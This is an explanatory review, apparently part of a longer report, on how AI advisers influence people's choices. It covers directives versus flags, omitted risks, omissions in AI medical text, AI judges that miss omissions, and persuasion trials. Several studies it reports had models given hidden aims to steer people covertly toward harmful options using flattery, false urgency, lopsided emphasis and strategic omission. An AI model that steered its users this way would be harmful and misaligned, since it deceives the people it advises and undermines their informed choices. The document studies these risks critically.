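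The experimenters randomly varied whether the man was white or African-American, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim. One group of participants got no AI advice, and the others got advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The biased version was much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American or Muslim men. Half of the advised groups saw a directive, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The rest saw a flag only if the model had marked the call for risk of violence.

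Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant bias. The table gives odds ratios for the four groups that received advice. A value of 1 means no effect, and higher values mean more calls to the police.

| | Directive, unbiased AI | Directive, biased AI | Flag, unbiased AI | Flag, biased AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect of the AI suggesting police** | | | | |
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
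| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| **African-American compared with white** | | | | |
| Clinicians | 0.72 | 1.54 | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Non-experts | 0.89 | 1.55 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| **Muslim compared with religion not mentioned** | | | | |
| Clinicians | 0.98 | 1.49 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts | 1.07 | 1.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Directives had a strong effect. An odds ratio of 2.82 would raise a clinician's chance of calling the police in a given case from 30% to about 55%. The biased directives made both clinicians and people without clinical training significantly more likely to call the police for African-American and for Muslim men, and clinical training gave no clear protection. When the same biased model gave flags instead of directives, neither group showed a significant bias.

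In MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, Adam's explanation is that a directive leaves little room for doubt, whereas a flag lets people interpret the situation for themselves. This fits the clinicians' results fairly well, since they followed flags from the unbiased model to some extent (1.57) but not flags from the biased one (0.87). Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model's flags unreasonable because it recommended calling the police so often.

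The non-experts hardly responded to flags from either model, so the biased model's flags may have done no harm simply because people ignored them. A clinic that presented advice in a way people ignored would avoid the harm of bad advice, but it would also lose the benefit of good advice.

Besides their wording, the two formats differed in when they showed a message. When the model did not indicate a need for the police, participants in the directive groups read a recommendation to send medical help, while those in the flag groups saw nothing. The biased directives could therefore widen the gap by recommending the police for some men and medical help for others, whereas a flag could only push participants towards calling the police. An experiment that displayed "low risk of violence" in the cases without a flag would separate the effect of being told what to do from the effect of receiving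 any message.

The evidence that flags removed the bias is also less uniform than it appears in the table. A significant effect for directives and a non-significant one for flags do not by themselves show that the two effects differ. A rough calculation from the published intervals shows that biased directives and biased flags clearly differed in their effect on decisions about Muslim men, for both clinicians and non-experts. For African-American men, the difference could be chance in either group. The difference in how closely people followed the biased model is much clearer, at 2.82 for directives against 0.87 for flags among clinicians, and 3.82 against 0.99 among non-experts.

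Flags can also favour certain goals and values. *Owning Decisions* argues that this can happen even when an AI only describes a case. In the hotline experiment, the flag reported a risk of violence. A system that instead flagged calls in which a police visit might endanger the caller would also only describe the case, but it could push decisions the other way. The clinic's adviser would face a similar choice between flagging a patient's risk of death and flagging her risk of nerve damage.

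A "recommended" label falls between these two formats because it endorses an option without ordering anyone to take it. Such labels can influence an AI adviser before they reach a human reader. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, the 2025 study of AI shopping agents, found that models favoured products the shop endorsed and avoided those marked as sponsored. If an adviser treats a supplier's badge as evidence of quality and then recommends the product without mentioning the badge, the recommendation looks like the adviser's independent judgement and the reader cannot discount the badge.

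## What happens when a plan leaves out a risk?

A missing risk is harder to notice than a slanted phrase or a ticked box because nothing on the page shows it. If the clinic's adviser writes that 10 of 100 surgery patients die within five years, the patient can work out that 90 survive. But she can't ask about nerve damage the adviser left out unless she thinks of it herself.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people allow for omitted risks. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts everything that could go wrong into branches, and theirs covered the reasons a car fails to start. The full tree had branches for faults such as a flat battery or a defective ignition system, plus one for "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Some saw a tree with three branches removed. Those faults still happen to cars,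 so their share should have moved to "all other problems".

People who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". Removing the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism should have raised this to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics did better, though their estimate rose only about half as much as it should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still adjusted too little. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made people think it more important, so an adviser could make a benefit look bigger by listing it as two.

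Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three reasons people might overlook causes left out of a fault tree. People may not think of causes they aren't shown. They may be unsure what belongs under "other" and count an ignition fault as a battery fault. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, which is reasonable if that person is reliable.

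Consumer researchers, notably Frank Kardes and David Sanbonmatsu, call the same tendency omission neglect. In their experiments, people formed strong opinions of a product from a few favourable features, but their opinions became more moderate when something drew attention to what was missing, such as a fuller description of a competing product. A patient who reads only about surgery has no such comparison. If the page also covers the drug but lists side effects only for the drug, she may notice the gap or conclude that surgery has none.

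### How readers should treat silence

In theory, a sceptical reader can protect herself by assuming the worst about anything the adviser leaves out. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed this argument in 1981. Suppose the rate of nerve damage is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 in 100. The adviser knows the rate and wants the patient to choose surgery. It can't lie about the rate, but it can leave it out.

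If the patient takes silence to mean an average rate of 5, an adviser with a lower figure does better by stating it. Only rates from 5 to 10 then go unmentioned, so the patient should now take silence to mean 7.5. An adviser with a figure of 6 or 7 then has a reason to state it too, which raises the average for silence to 8.75. This continues until every adviser discloses except one with the worst possible figure, and the patient should take silence to mean 10.

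In experiments, people are often too trusting when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a game in which a sender saw a secret number and could reveal it or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number, and the sender earned more when the guess was high. Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses, which a patient deciding about one operation doesn't get. Senders predicted the receivers' guesses accurately on average, so they had good reason to expect to earn more by hiding a low number.

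The argument also requires the reader to know that the adviser has the information. An AI adviser may omit nerve damage because the trial report didn't mention it, or because the model missed the table. Suppose the adviser has no figure half of the time. If the adviser doesn't mention the risk, the patient should then assume it is about 5.9 in 100. This is the weighted average of the 50% of cases in which the adviser has no figure, where the expected rate is 5, and the 21% in which it is hiding a figure above 5.9, where the average is 7.9. An adviser with a figure of 8 therefore benefits from leaving it out, even if the patient is perfectly rational, because she will assume a lower risk.

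Knowing exactly how the adviser selects its facts doesn't fully protect the reader either. The doctor in the opening section who operated on 60 patients when only 30 would benefit was an adaptation of an example from Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). The same arithmetic applies to a missing risk. Suppose 30% of plans are safe, 70% carry a serious risk, and the reader adopts a plan if she is at least 50% confident that it is safe. The adviser never invents a risk, but it leaves out a fraction *q* of the real ones. When the reader sees no warning, the probability that the plan is safe is

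0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*)

When the adviser reports no serious risk, the chance that the plan has none stays at 50% or more as long as *q*, the share of serious risks the adviser omits, is no higher than 3/7, or about 43%. At that limit, the reader adopts 60 of every 100 plans, and half of those carry a serious risk. If a more cautious reader requires 75% confidence, the adviser can omit only one serious risk in seven, and she adopts 40 of every 100 plans.

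Suppose each safe plan she adopts is worth +1 to her and each risky one −1. With full disclosure, she adopts the 30 safe plans and gains 30. Under the selective rule, she gains 30 and loses 30, which is no better than refusing every plan unread. The omissions make the advice worthless to her, although the adviser never lied and she reasoned correctly. A trusting reader who assumes that the adviser mentions every risk does worse, because the adviser can omit all the risks and she will then adopt all 100 plans and lose 40 overall.

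Grossman and Milgrom assume that an adviser with a safe plan can prove it is safe. Here the adviser can't, because a safe plan looks the same as a risky one with the warning removed. The adviser is also assumed to fix its rule in advance. That fits an AI adviser fairly well, since one model may write plans for thousands of patients in the same way. But patients rarely know how often a model leaves out serious risks, so they can't do even the calculation above.

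### Omissions in AI medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI medical advice leaves out something important. The researchers built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, changing details to protect patients' identities. Eight language models suggested both sensible and harmful actions a doctor might take in each case, and merging duplicates left 4,249 actions. Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9.

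| Rating | Meaning | Error if the adviser gets it wrong | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | The doctor should do this | Omission | Severe, moderate, mild |
| 6, 5, 4 | Uncertain | None | None |
| 3, 2, 1 | The doctor should not do this | Commission (recommending a harmful action) | Mild, moderate, severe |

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. A language model matched each adviser's answer to the list of actions, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another.

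Twenty recent general models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Every system was still safer than doing nothing, which would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

Doing nothing can only cause errors of omission, so the 37% figure means that only 37% of cases contained an action whose omission counted as severe. If omissions also account for 80% of the worst system's errors, that system missed a vital step in roughly half of those cases.

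Some of these omissions may matter less than their label implies. Many concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might leave to the patient's own doctor, and the grading often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. But the grading could also have missed some omissions, because the list of actions came from eight language models. If none of them produced a particular step, no adviser would lose points for leaving it out.

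Most of the omissions in this study are missing steps, such as a test or a referral, rather than undisclosed drawbacks of a step the adviser recommends. The results show that AI plans are often incomplete, but not how often they recommend a step without disclosing a risk such as nerve damage.

In April 2026 Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each wrote management plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions:

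- internet search and medical references, but no AI;
- a chat window with GPT-5.4;
- any resource they liked, including AI tools.

The grading system scored each plan for omissions and harmful recommendations, weighting mild, moderate and severe errors 1, 8 and 24. In a case with one vital action, two moderately important ones and four minor ones, the weights add up to 44. A plan that misses only the vital action covers 45% of that total, while one that misses only the four minor actions covers 91%.

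Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that didn't. Those who actually used AI did better still, but they chose to use it, so that difference could partly reflect their skill or the difficulty of the case. Even with AI, physicians scored below the leading models working alone. Their conversations with GPT-5.4 explain part of the gap. Physicians sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and left out many appropriate actions that the model had suggested.

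Physicians also included appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either alone. That doesn't mean doctors should accept every suggestion, because the raters considered only medical harm to the patient, not cost or the burden on the health system. The scores therefore favour thoroughness more than a real clinic would, and a physician may have had a good reason to leave out an additional test.

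A plan can therefore be incomplete even when the adviser's answer is complete, because the person using the answer can also leave things out. The study didn't test the same advice with and without a particular risk, so it can't show how much an omission changes physicians' choices.

### Omissions in other AI text

Omissions outnumber false statements in several other kinds of AI medical text. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (Ni, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern after annotators checked answers from one model, Llama 3.3, to 2,075 artificial questions about mental health. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites two evaluations that found the same pattern in AI summaries of patients' records.

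| Text | Omissions | False or invented content |
|---|---|---|
| All mental health answers | 13.2% of answers | 6.5% of answers |
| Answers about crisis and suicidality | 36.2% of answers | 4.3% of answers |
| 147 AI summaries of patient charts | 46 in total | 5 in total |
| GPT-4 summaries of emergency visits | 47% of summaries | 42% of summaries |

Ni and colleagues counted an answer as an omission if it lacked safety guidance the person needed, such as crisis contacts, even if the person hadn't asked for it. Omissions were most common on the topic where they could do the most harm, and they tended to follow longer, more complicated questions. Llama 3.3 is old by the standards of late 2026, so its omission rates may not apply to current models.

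AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, also leave out information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. Fox and colleagues also compared 98 notes written by clinicians, from two public collections, with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and in the larger collection the most common kind was a missing fact. Not all of these discrepancies are mistakes, because a short note can leave out parts of a conversation for good reason.

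An adviser may also report a finding but leave out the caveat that limits it. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading models six business scenarios in which the evidence showed a correlation but couldn't establish causation. When the prompt asked for an academic assessment, the models cautioned against inferring causation in 91.7% to 100% of responses. When it asked for practical advice about the same data, they did so in only 6.7% to 18.3%. Of 200 responses to prompts that specifically requested a recommendation or a rationale, only one included this caution.

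When asked to reconsider their advice "from the perspective of causal relationships", the models restored the caution in 71.4% to 100% of cases. That wording strongly hints at what was missing, so a general request to double-check might not work as well. All six scenarios were about companies adopting AI, so the rates could differ for medical advice.

Dewri (2025) describes a similar case in *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents*. He asked GPT-4o whether an organisation would erase his personal data on request under European law. It answered yes and explained how to apply, but did not mention that the law allows exceptions. When he added "Provide a comprehensive answer" to the question, the response included a paragraph on the exceptions. This is only one example, but like Okumura's results, it suggests that a model often omits something because the user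 doesn't seem to be asking for it, not because the model lacks the information. A patient who asks "how do I prepare for surgery?" may get an accurate answer that leaves out the risk of nerve damage.

### Why AI judges miss omissions

Developers often check AI-written text with an AI judge, a second model that reads both the text and its source and flags problems. Fox and colleagues tested whether such judges detect missing facts. They started with notes of medical consultations that they had checked against the transcripts, then made flawed copies by removing a fact from some and adding or altering one in others. They tried eight designs for the judge, which differed in what it had to check, how it answered, and whether it judged each note once or eight times.

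The eight judge designs scored the flawed version of a note lower than the complete version for 79% to 94% of the notes with added or altered facts, but for only 50% to 63% of those with a missing fact. A judge that guessed would score the flawed version lower half of the time.

Missing facts are harder for the judge to catch than false statements because there is no sentence to compare with the transcript. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models compared an original document with an edited copy. The models found insertions easily but did far worse at finding deletions, even though they had both versions. One proposed reason is that the attention mechanism, which a language model uses to weigh the words in its input against each other, has nothing to weigh where words have been deleted from the edited copy.

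Telling the judge to look for missing information made it flag more notes but hardly improved its accuracy. The designs that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of notes without one. Better wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt tuning didn't solve the problem within the same computing limits. Human reviewers don't seem to find omissions harder to catch than false statements. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians checking AI-drafted messages caught only about a quarter to a third of errors, but they did about equally well on both types.

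### Listing the expected facts first

An AI judge finds omissions better if it first lists the facts the text should contain. For the clinic's plan, the list might include "4 in 100 surgery patients have lasting nerve damage". The judge then checks the plan for that fact, which is a much more specific task than deciding whether anything is missing.

Fox and colleagues built a pipeline in which one model extracts facts from the transcript without access to the note, another checks and grades the list, and a judge then marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent in the note. Separately, an automatic prompt optimiser produced a single prompt that has one model follow much the same procedure. The table compares these methods with two of the ordinary designs.

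| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, score out of 10 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Ordinary judge, yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Pipeline with a list of facts | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with a list of facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt detects more omissions and costs about a tenth as much, but the pipeline produces fewer false alarms and identifies the missing fact. The researchers chose the thresholds for both methods after seeing results, which may make both look slightly better than they are. On 47 consultations that they had not used for prompt tuning, the pipeline flagged 20.6% of notes with an omission and 2.1% of complete notes. Fox works for Composo, which uses an AI judge in its evaluation product.

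Both methods still miss most omissions, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a note is complete. Suppose 300 of 1,000 notes have an important omission. The single prompt would flag about 111 of them, along with 43 complete notes. Of the 846 notes it passed, 189 would still have an omission. A clinic that treated those 846 notes as complete would be wrong about 22% of them, compared with 30% if it treated all 1,000 as complete without checking.

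Omissions are especially hard to detect in notes that mention the same fact twice. If the main statement is removed but a passing reference remains, both methods usually miss the loss. For example, a plan could leave nerve damage out of its list of risks but mention "nerve problems" in a paragraph about recovery. A judge might count the risk as present even though few readers would notice it.

A list of every fact in a long hospital record would be too long to be useful, so a detector also has to decide which facts matter. To build OmitEHR, Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record a doctor would cover in the summary of the stay. For a new patient, OmitEHR picks the 100 sentences most likely to matter, and a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one. The whole check takes less than 20 seconds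 and costs between $0.03 and $0.13.

Two clinicians independently reviewed OmitEHR's ten strongest candidate omissions for each of 25 AI-written summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 candidates as clinically meaningful, and both confirmed 71. OmitEHR found at least one omission that both considered meaningful in 24 of the 25 summaries. When a language model judged importance instead, at least one clinician confirmed 83 candidates and both confirmed 17.

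These results measure how many of the flagged omissions were real. They don't measure how many the system missed, because the clinicians didn't search each full record for others. Each flagged omission also came with an AI-written explanation of its context, which may have made it seem more important. The test included no sentences that the summaries already covered, so it couldn't measure how often clinicians would wrongly confirm an omission. The gap between 141 and 71 shows that clinicians often disagree about what a summary should include.

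A system trained on doctors' summaries also learns to leave out what they leave out. If surgeons at a hospital rarely record the risk of nerve damage, a system trained on their summaries will tend to rank that risk as unimportant.

Checking a plan is harder than checking a summary, because the missing risk may not be in any document the judge receives. Fox and colleagues could use the transcript, and Lin and colleagues could use the patient's record. The clinic would have to supply trial reports or guidelines, or write its own list of risks, similar to the checklists and decision aids that people use. It would then face the same problem as the drivers and mechanics who looked at an incomplete fault tree, because a plan can pass every check on the list and still omit a risk that the list also omits.

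Several models may produce a more complete list than one. In the NOHARM tests, scores improved by 2.6 percentage points more when a model reviewed an answer from another company's model than when it reviewed its own. But models trained on the same medical literature can share the same gaps. If none of them lists nerve damage, using them to check the plan won't reveal that it is missing.

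## How far can an AI that is trying to steer a choice move it?

Most of the experiments on wording, order, defaults and omission changed only one feature of a text. An AI adviser told to promote one option can change all of these features at once. It can also add arguments, flatter the reader, answer her objections and invent facts. In several trials, researchers gave AI systems such instructions and measured what people chose.

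These trials give only a rough upper limit for the effect of wording and emphasis, because the AI could also use arguments and false claims. If a clinic told its AI adviser to push surgery and the share of patients choosing it rose by 30 percentage points, wording and emphasis would account for at most 30 points, unless the arguments backfired. The limit applies only to the readers, models and stakes in that trial, and a more capable model might exceed it. The experimenters in these trials told the AI what to aim for, whereas a commercial adviser might acquire a weaker aim through training.

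### An adviser with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people three invented decisions each. About half made decisions about purchases, such as a fitness tracker or weight-loss pills, and the rest about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For the fitness tracker, the harmful options were a suspiciously cheap one that might not exist, one that cost more than the budget, and one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the budget.

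Participants rated the four options out of 10, talked to an adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The adviser was always GPT-4o, with one of three sets of instructions:

- The neutral adviser had to give unbiased help.
- The adviser with a hidden aim scored 100 points if the participant came to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the good one.
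- The third adviser had the same hidden aim, plus a list of eleven known tactics such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Ended on the good option | 48.4% | 14.9% | 15.8% |
| Called the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned signs of steering | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
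| **Emotional problems** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Ended on the good option | 65.8% | 36.9% | 39.8% |
| Called the adviser helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of steering | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

The abstract gives rates of harmful switching for purchases that differ from those in the table, 35.8% with the neutral adviser and 62.3% with the hidden aim. The table uses the figures from the results section because only those add up to 100% with the other outcomes. A later version of the study also corrected Sabour and colleagues' original claim that people with emotional problems were more likely than shoppers to keep a harmful choice. In the data, they were more likely to keep the good one.

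A "harmful switch" includes moving from one harmful option to another, which may leave a person no worse off. The share of people who ended on the good option, which combines two of the study's categories, is a better measure of the harm. That share was 33.5 percentage points lower with the hidden-aim adviser than with the neutral one for purchases, and 28.9 points lower for emotional problems.

Every group had an adviser, so part of that gap comes from the neutral adviser's help. In the purchases, the neutral adviser raised the average rating of the good option from 6.2 to 7.2. The adviser with a hidden aim lowered that rating only from 6.4 to 5.8, but raised the rating of the option it was promoting from 5.5 to 7.0. Compared with no advice at all, the steering probably harmed people less than the table suggests.

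The list of tactics made little difference to what people chose. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to cause harm, even without sophisticated methods. But the adviser without the list still had the participant's personality scores and instructions to reason about that person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before each reply, so it may have worked out many of the same tactics itself.

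The adviser with the list combined presentation with other kinds of influence. In the purchase conversations, it tried to attach pleasant feelings to the promoted option in 30% of its messages, diverted attention from drawbacks in 23% and recast a disadvantage as a benefit in 16%. These tactics mostly work through framing and emphasis. In another 3.9% of messages, it used invented evidence. If those messages were scattered at random, about a third of the conversations would contain at least one. The study can't show how many people would have switched without those messages.

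Most people called the adviser helpful even when it had steered them, although for purchase decisions the version with tactics scored significantly lower than the neutral one. The question about steering was open-ended, so some participants may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

Participants in this trial did not buy anything or follow the advice in their own lives. They judged unnamed products against an invented person's needs, so they had no experience of their own to compare with the adviser's account. A patient deciding about her own surgery would know more about what she wants and would probably check more of what the adviser told her, but she would also know less about surgery than most people know about shopping.

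### Placement against persuasion

A shopping trial comes closer to separating the effect of presentation from that of argument. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Software secretly picked a fifth of the displayed books at random as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

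The detection score in the table is the share of the books participants identified as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
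| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model instructed to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If the promotion had no effect, people would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Putting it first in the chat raised that share by about 7 percentage points (95% interval roughly 2 to 11). Because the first position was assigned at random and the descriptions stayed neutral, this is the closest available test of how the order of an AI adviser's list affects human readers. Most of the experiments on short lists also found a small effect.

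The instruction to persuade added another 34 points. All the books came from the same catalogue and matched the reader's request, so the extra shift came from what the model wrote about them. Salvi and colleagues compared the descriptions of sponsored and other books within each conversation. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 points more common for the sponsored books, and appeals to the reader's own tastes were 65 points more common. Caveats or warnings were 55 points more common for the other books, and flat descriptions were 42 points more common. Embellishment was 43 points more common for the sponsored books, but outright false claims were only 3 points more common.

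Much of this is framing and emphasis, so the 34 points are a more informative limit than Sabour and colleagues' result. Judging by the 34 points, a model that rarely invents facts can still move about a third of readers, at least when every option is acceptable and little depends on the choice.

Caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them were the two strongest predictors that a reader would choose the sponsored book, ahead of praise for the sponsored book itself. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. When the models were told to hide their intent, the gap fell to 29 words and the persuasion weakened. This is the best evidence so far that giving one option more space shifts choices. It isn't conclusive, because the models chose what to write in response to each reader, and some readers may have been easier both to write for and to persuade.

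If the clinic's adviser followed this pattern, it would describe surgery warmly and at length, then give the drug two dull sentences and a warning about monthly blood tests. Every statement could be true, and a reviewer who checked only the claims about surgery would find nothing wrong.

With the labels, people chose sponsored books 5.7 points less often, a difference that was not statistically significant. A rough interval from the published standard errors runs from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so the labels may have had a modest effect or none. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled version about three weeks after the unlabelled one, so the comparison is slightly less reliable than one within a single experiment. It seems clear that most of the persuasion survived the advance warning.

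Few participants noticed the steering. Of those who talked to an openly persuasive model, 22.3% reported any bias, and they were usually right about which books it had promoted. When the books' position was the only means of steering, participants who reported bias mostly named the wrong books.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take one dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had really convinced people. But the choice may have mattered little to most people in every group, since well over half preferred a dollar to a book that sold for at least $2.99. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Patients may hold more firmly to their preferences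 when a choice affects their health.

### Steering without any argument

A system can also steer people without writing anything to them. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making* (2020), Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan trained a neural network to predict how people respond in simple tasks, then trained a second system to exploit those predictions. In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options that sometimes gave a reward. The second system decided when each option would give one, but it had to assign the same total number of rewards to both.

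People chose the option the system favoured about 70% of the time, although neither option was better overall. If they would otherwise have chosen each option equally often, timing alone shifted their choices by about 20 percentage points. In another task, people made more mistakes when the system changed only the order of the symbols they had to respond to.

Argument and false claims can't explain this result, but the effect depends on repetition. The system influenced what people learned from their own experience over many choices, while someone deciding on surgery chooses once and sees the result much later. The method would transfer more easily to an adviser that people consult every day, such as one that suggests exercises or investments and can choose when to show them good news.

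### Steering a budget

In most of these trials, people pick one option from a short list. A plan usually has several parts, and a reader can accept some and adjust others. Jillian Fisher and colleagues used a task of this kind in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). About 300 American Democrats and Republicans played the mayor of a city and divided money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They drafted a budget, discussed it with a model, then revised it. Some models had instructions to favour liberal or conservative views, and others did not.

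People moved their budgets in the direction of the model's bias, even when that bias conflicted with their own party's. Someone revising a budget can concede a little on each line without ever rejecting her first draft, so this kind of influence may be harder to notice than a switch from one product to another. The biased models also argued for their positions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of presentation. The budget task has no correct answer, so a change isn't necessarily a mistake.

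The AI may also influence a plan while the person is still writing it. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which biased autocomplete suggestions shifted writers' own attitudes on social issues, often without their awareness. A doctor who drafts a treatment plan with such a tool might believe the finished plan is entirely her own judgement.

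### Why AI arguments persuade

Research on political persuasion has used much larger samples and shows more clearly what makes a model's arguments persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models in conversations with almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Training models further to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The most effective strategy was to give people a lot of information, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

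These are relative increases, so a 51% improvement would turn a gain of 8 points in average agreement into about 12.

A 2026 study compared models with skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation about it. Compared with a conversation about something else, the models raised average agreement by about 13 points. The humans had less effect:

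- ordinary online workers, 4.7 points;
- professional canvassers, 6.9 points;
- online workers who had done best in a persuasion tournament, 7.2 points;
- elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3 points;
- elite debaters after coaching with the AI that had beaten them, 9.7 points.

A rise of 13 points in average agreement could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that a quarter of people moved by 50 points and nobody else moved, so it doesn't show that 13% more people would adopt a plan. One of the study's results is closer to a shift in choices. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, against 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of human persuader. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how many people would have changed sides without any persuasion.

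The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. A model typically wrote 294 words in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to a similar length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

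Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and people felt they had learned as much from them. How strongly people felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. The experimenters didn't vary the number of claims separately from length and speed, so they can't tell which of these drives the effect. Each extra claim might persuade a little, more claims might raise the chance of including one that suits the reader, or people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case.

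If readers of plans respond in the same way, an adviser could steer them toward surgery by listing ten minor advantages alongside the survival figure. Even if all ten were true, the list would mislead a reader who counts the points for and against.

### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's stated opinion is easier than changing what they do. In the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether a conversation could lead people to give away money. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a company that had raised money for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to the charity. Compared with people who had talked about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 7 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more.

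Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Adopting a plan is more like deciding whether to give than deciding how much. The AI also had instructions to provide facts about what donations achieve, so its success reflects both which facts it chose and how it worded them. People stood to lose only part of a £1 bonus, so the result may not extend to choosing a treatment that takes three months to recover from.

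The effects also faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on agreement had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

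A temporary effect can still have permanent results if the reader acts on the advice immediately. A patient who signs the consent form on the day she reads the plan may have the operation before the adviser's influence wears off. If she waits several weeks, some of the influence may have gone, but the follow-up doesn't show how much because it took no measurements between the day of the conversation and several months later. A treatment that requires repeated decisions, such as a daily drug, would give her more chances to reconsider, but the adviser could also use them to persuade her again.

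## Do people catch the faults in a whole plan when asked to approve it?

When an adviser presents a plan with several steps, the reader often approves or rejects the whole sequence at once.

Suppose the clinic's adviser writes a ten-step plan for surgery. In step 2, it relies on a three-year-old heart test to declare the patient fit for an anaesthetic, when it should order a new test. Steps 3 to 10 cover booking the operating theatre, arranging physiotherapy and setting a date for her return to work. All of these steps depend on her being fit, so by the end her fitness looks settled, although nothing after step 2 adds evidence about her heart.

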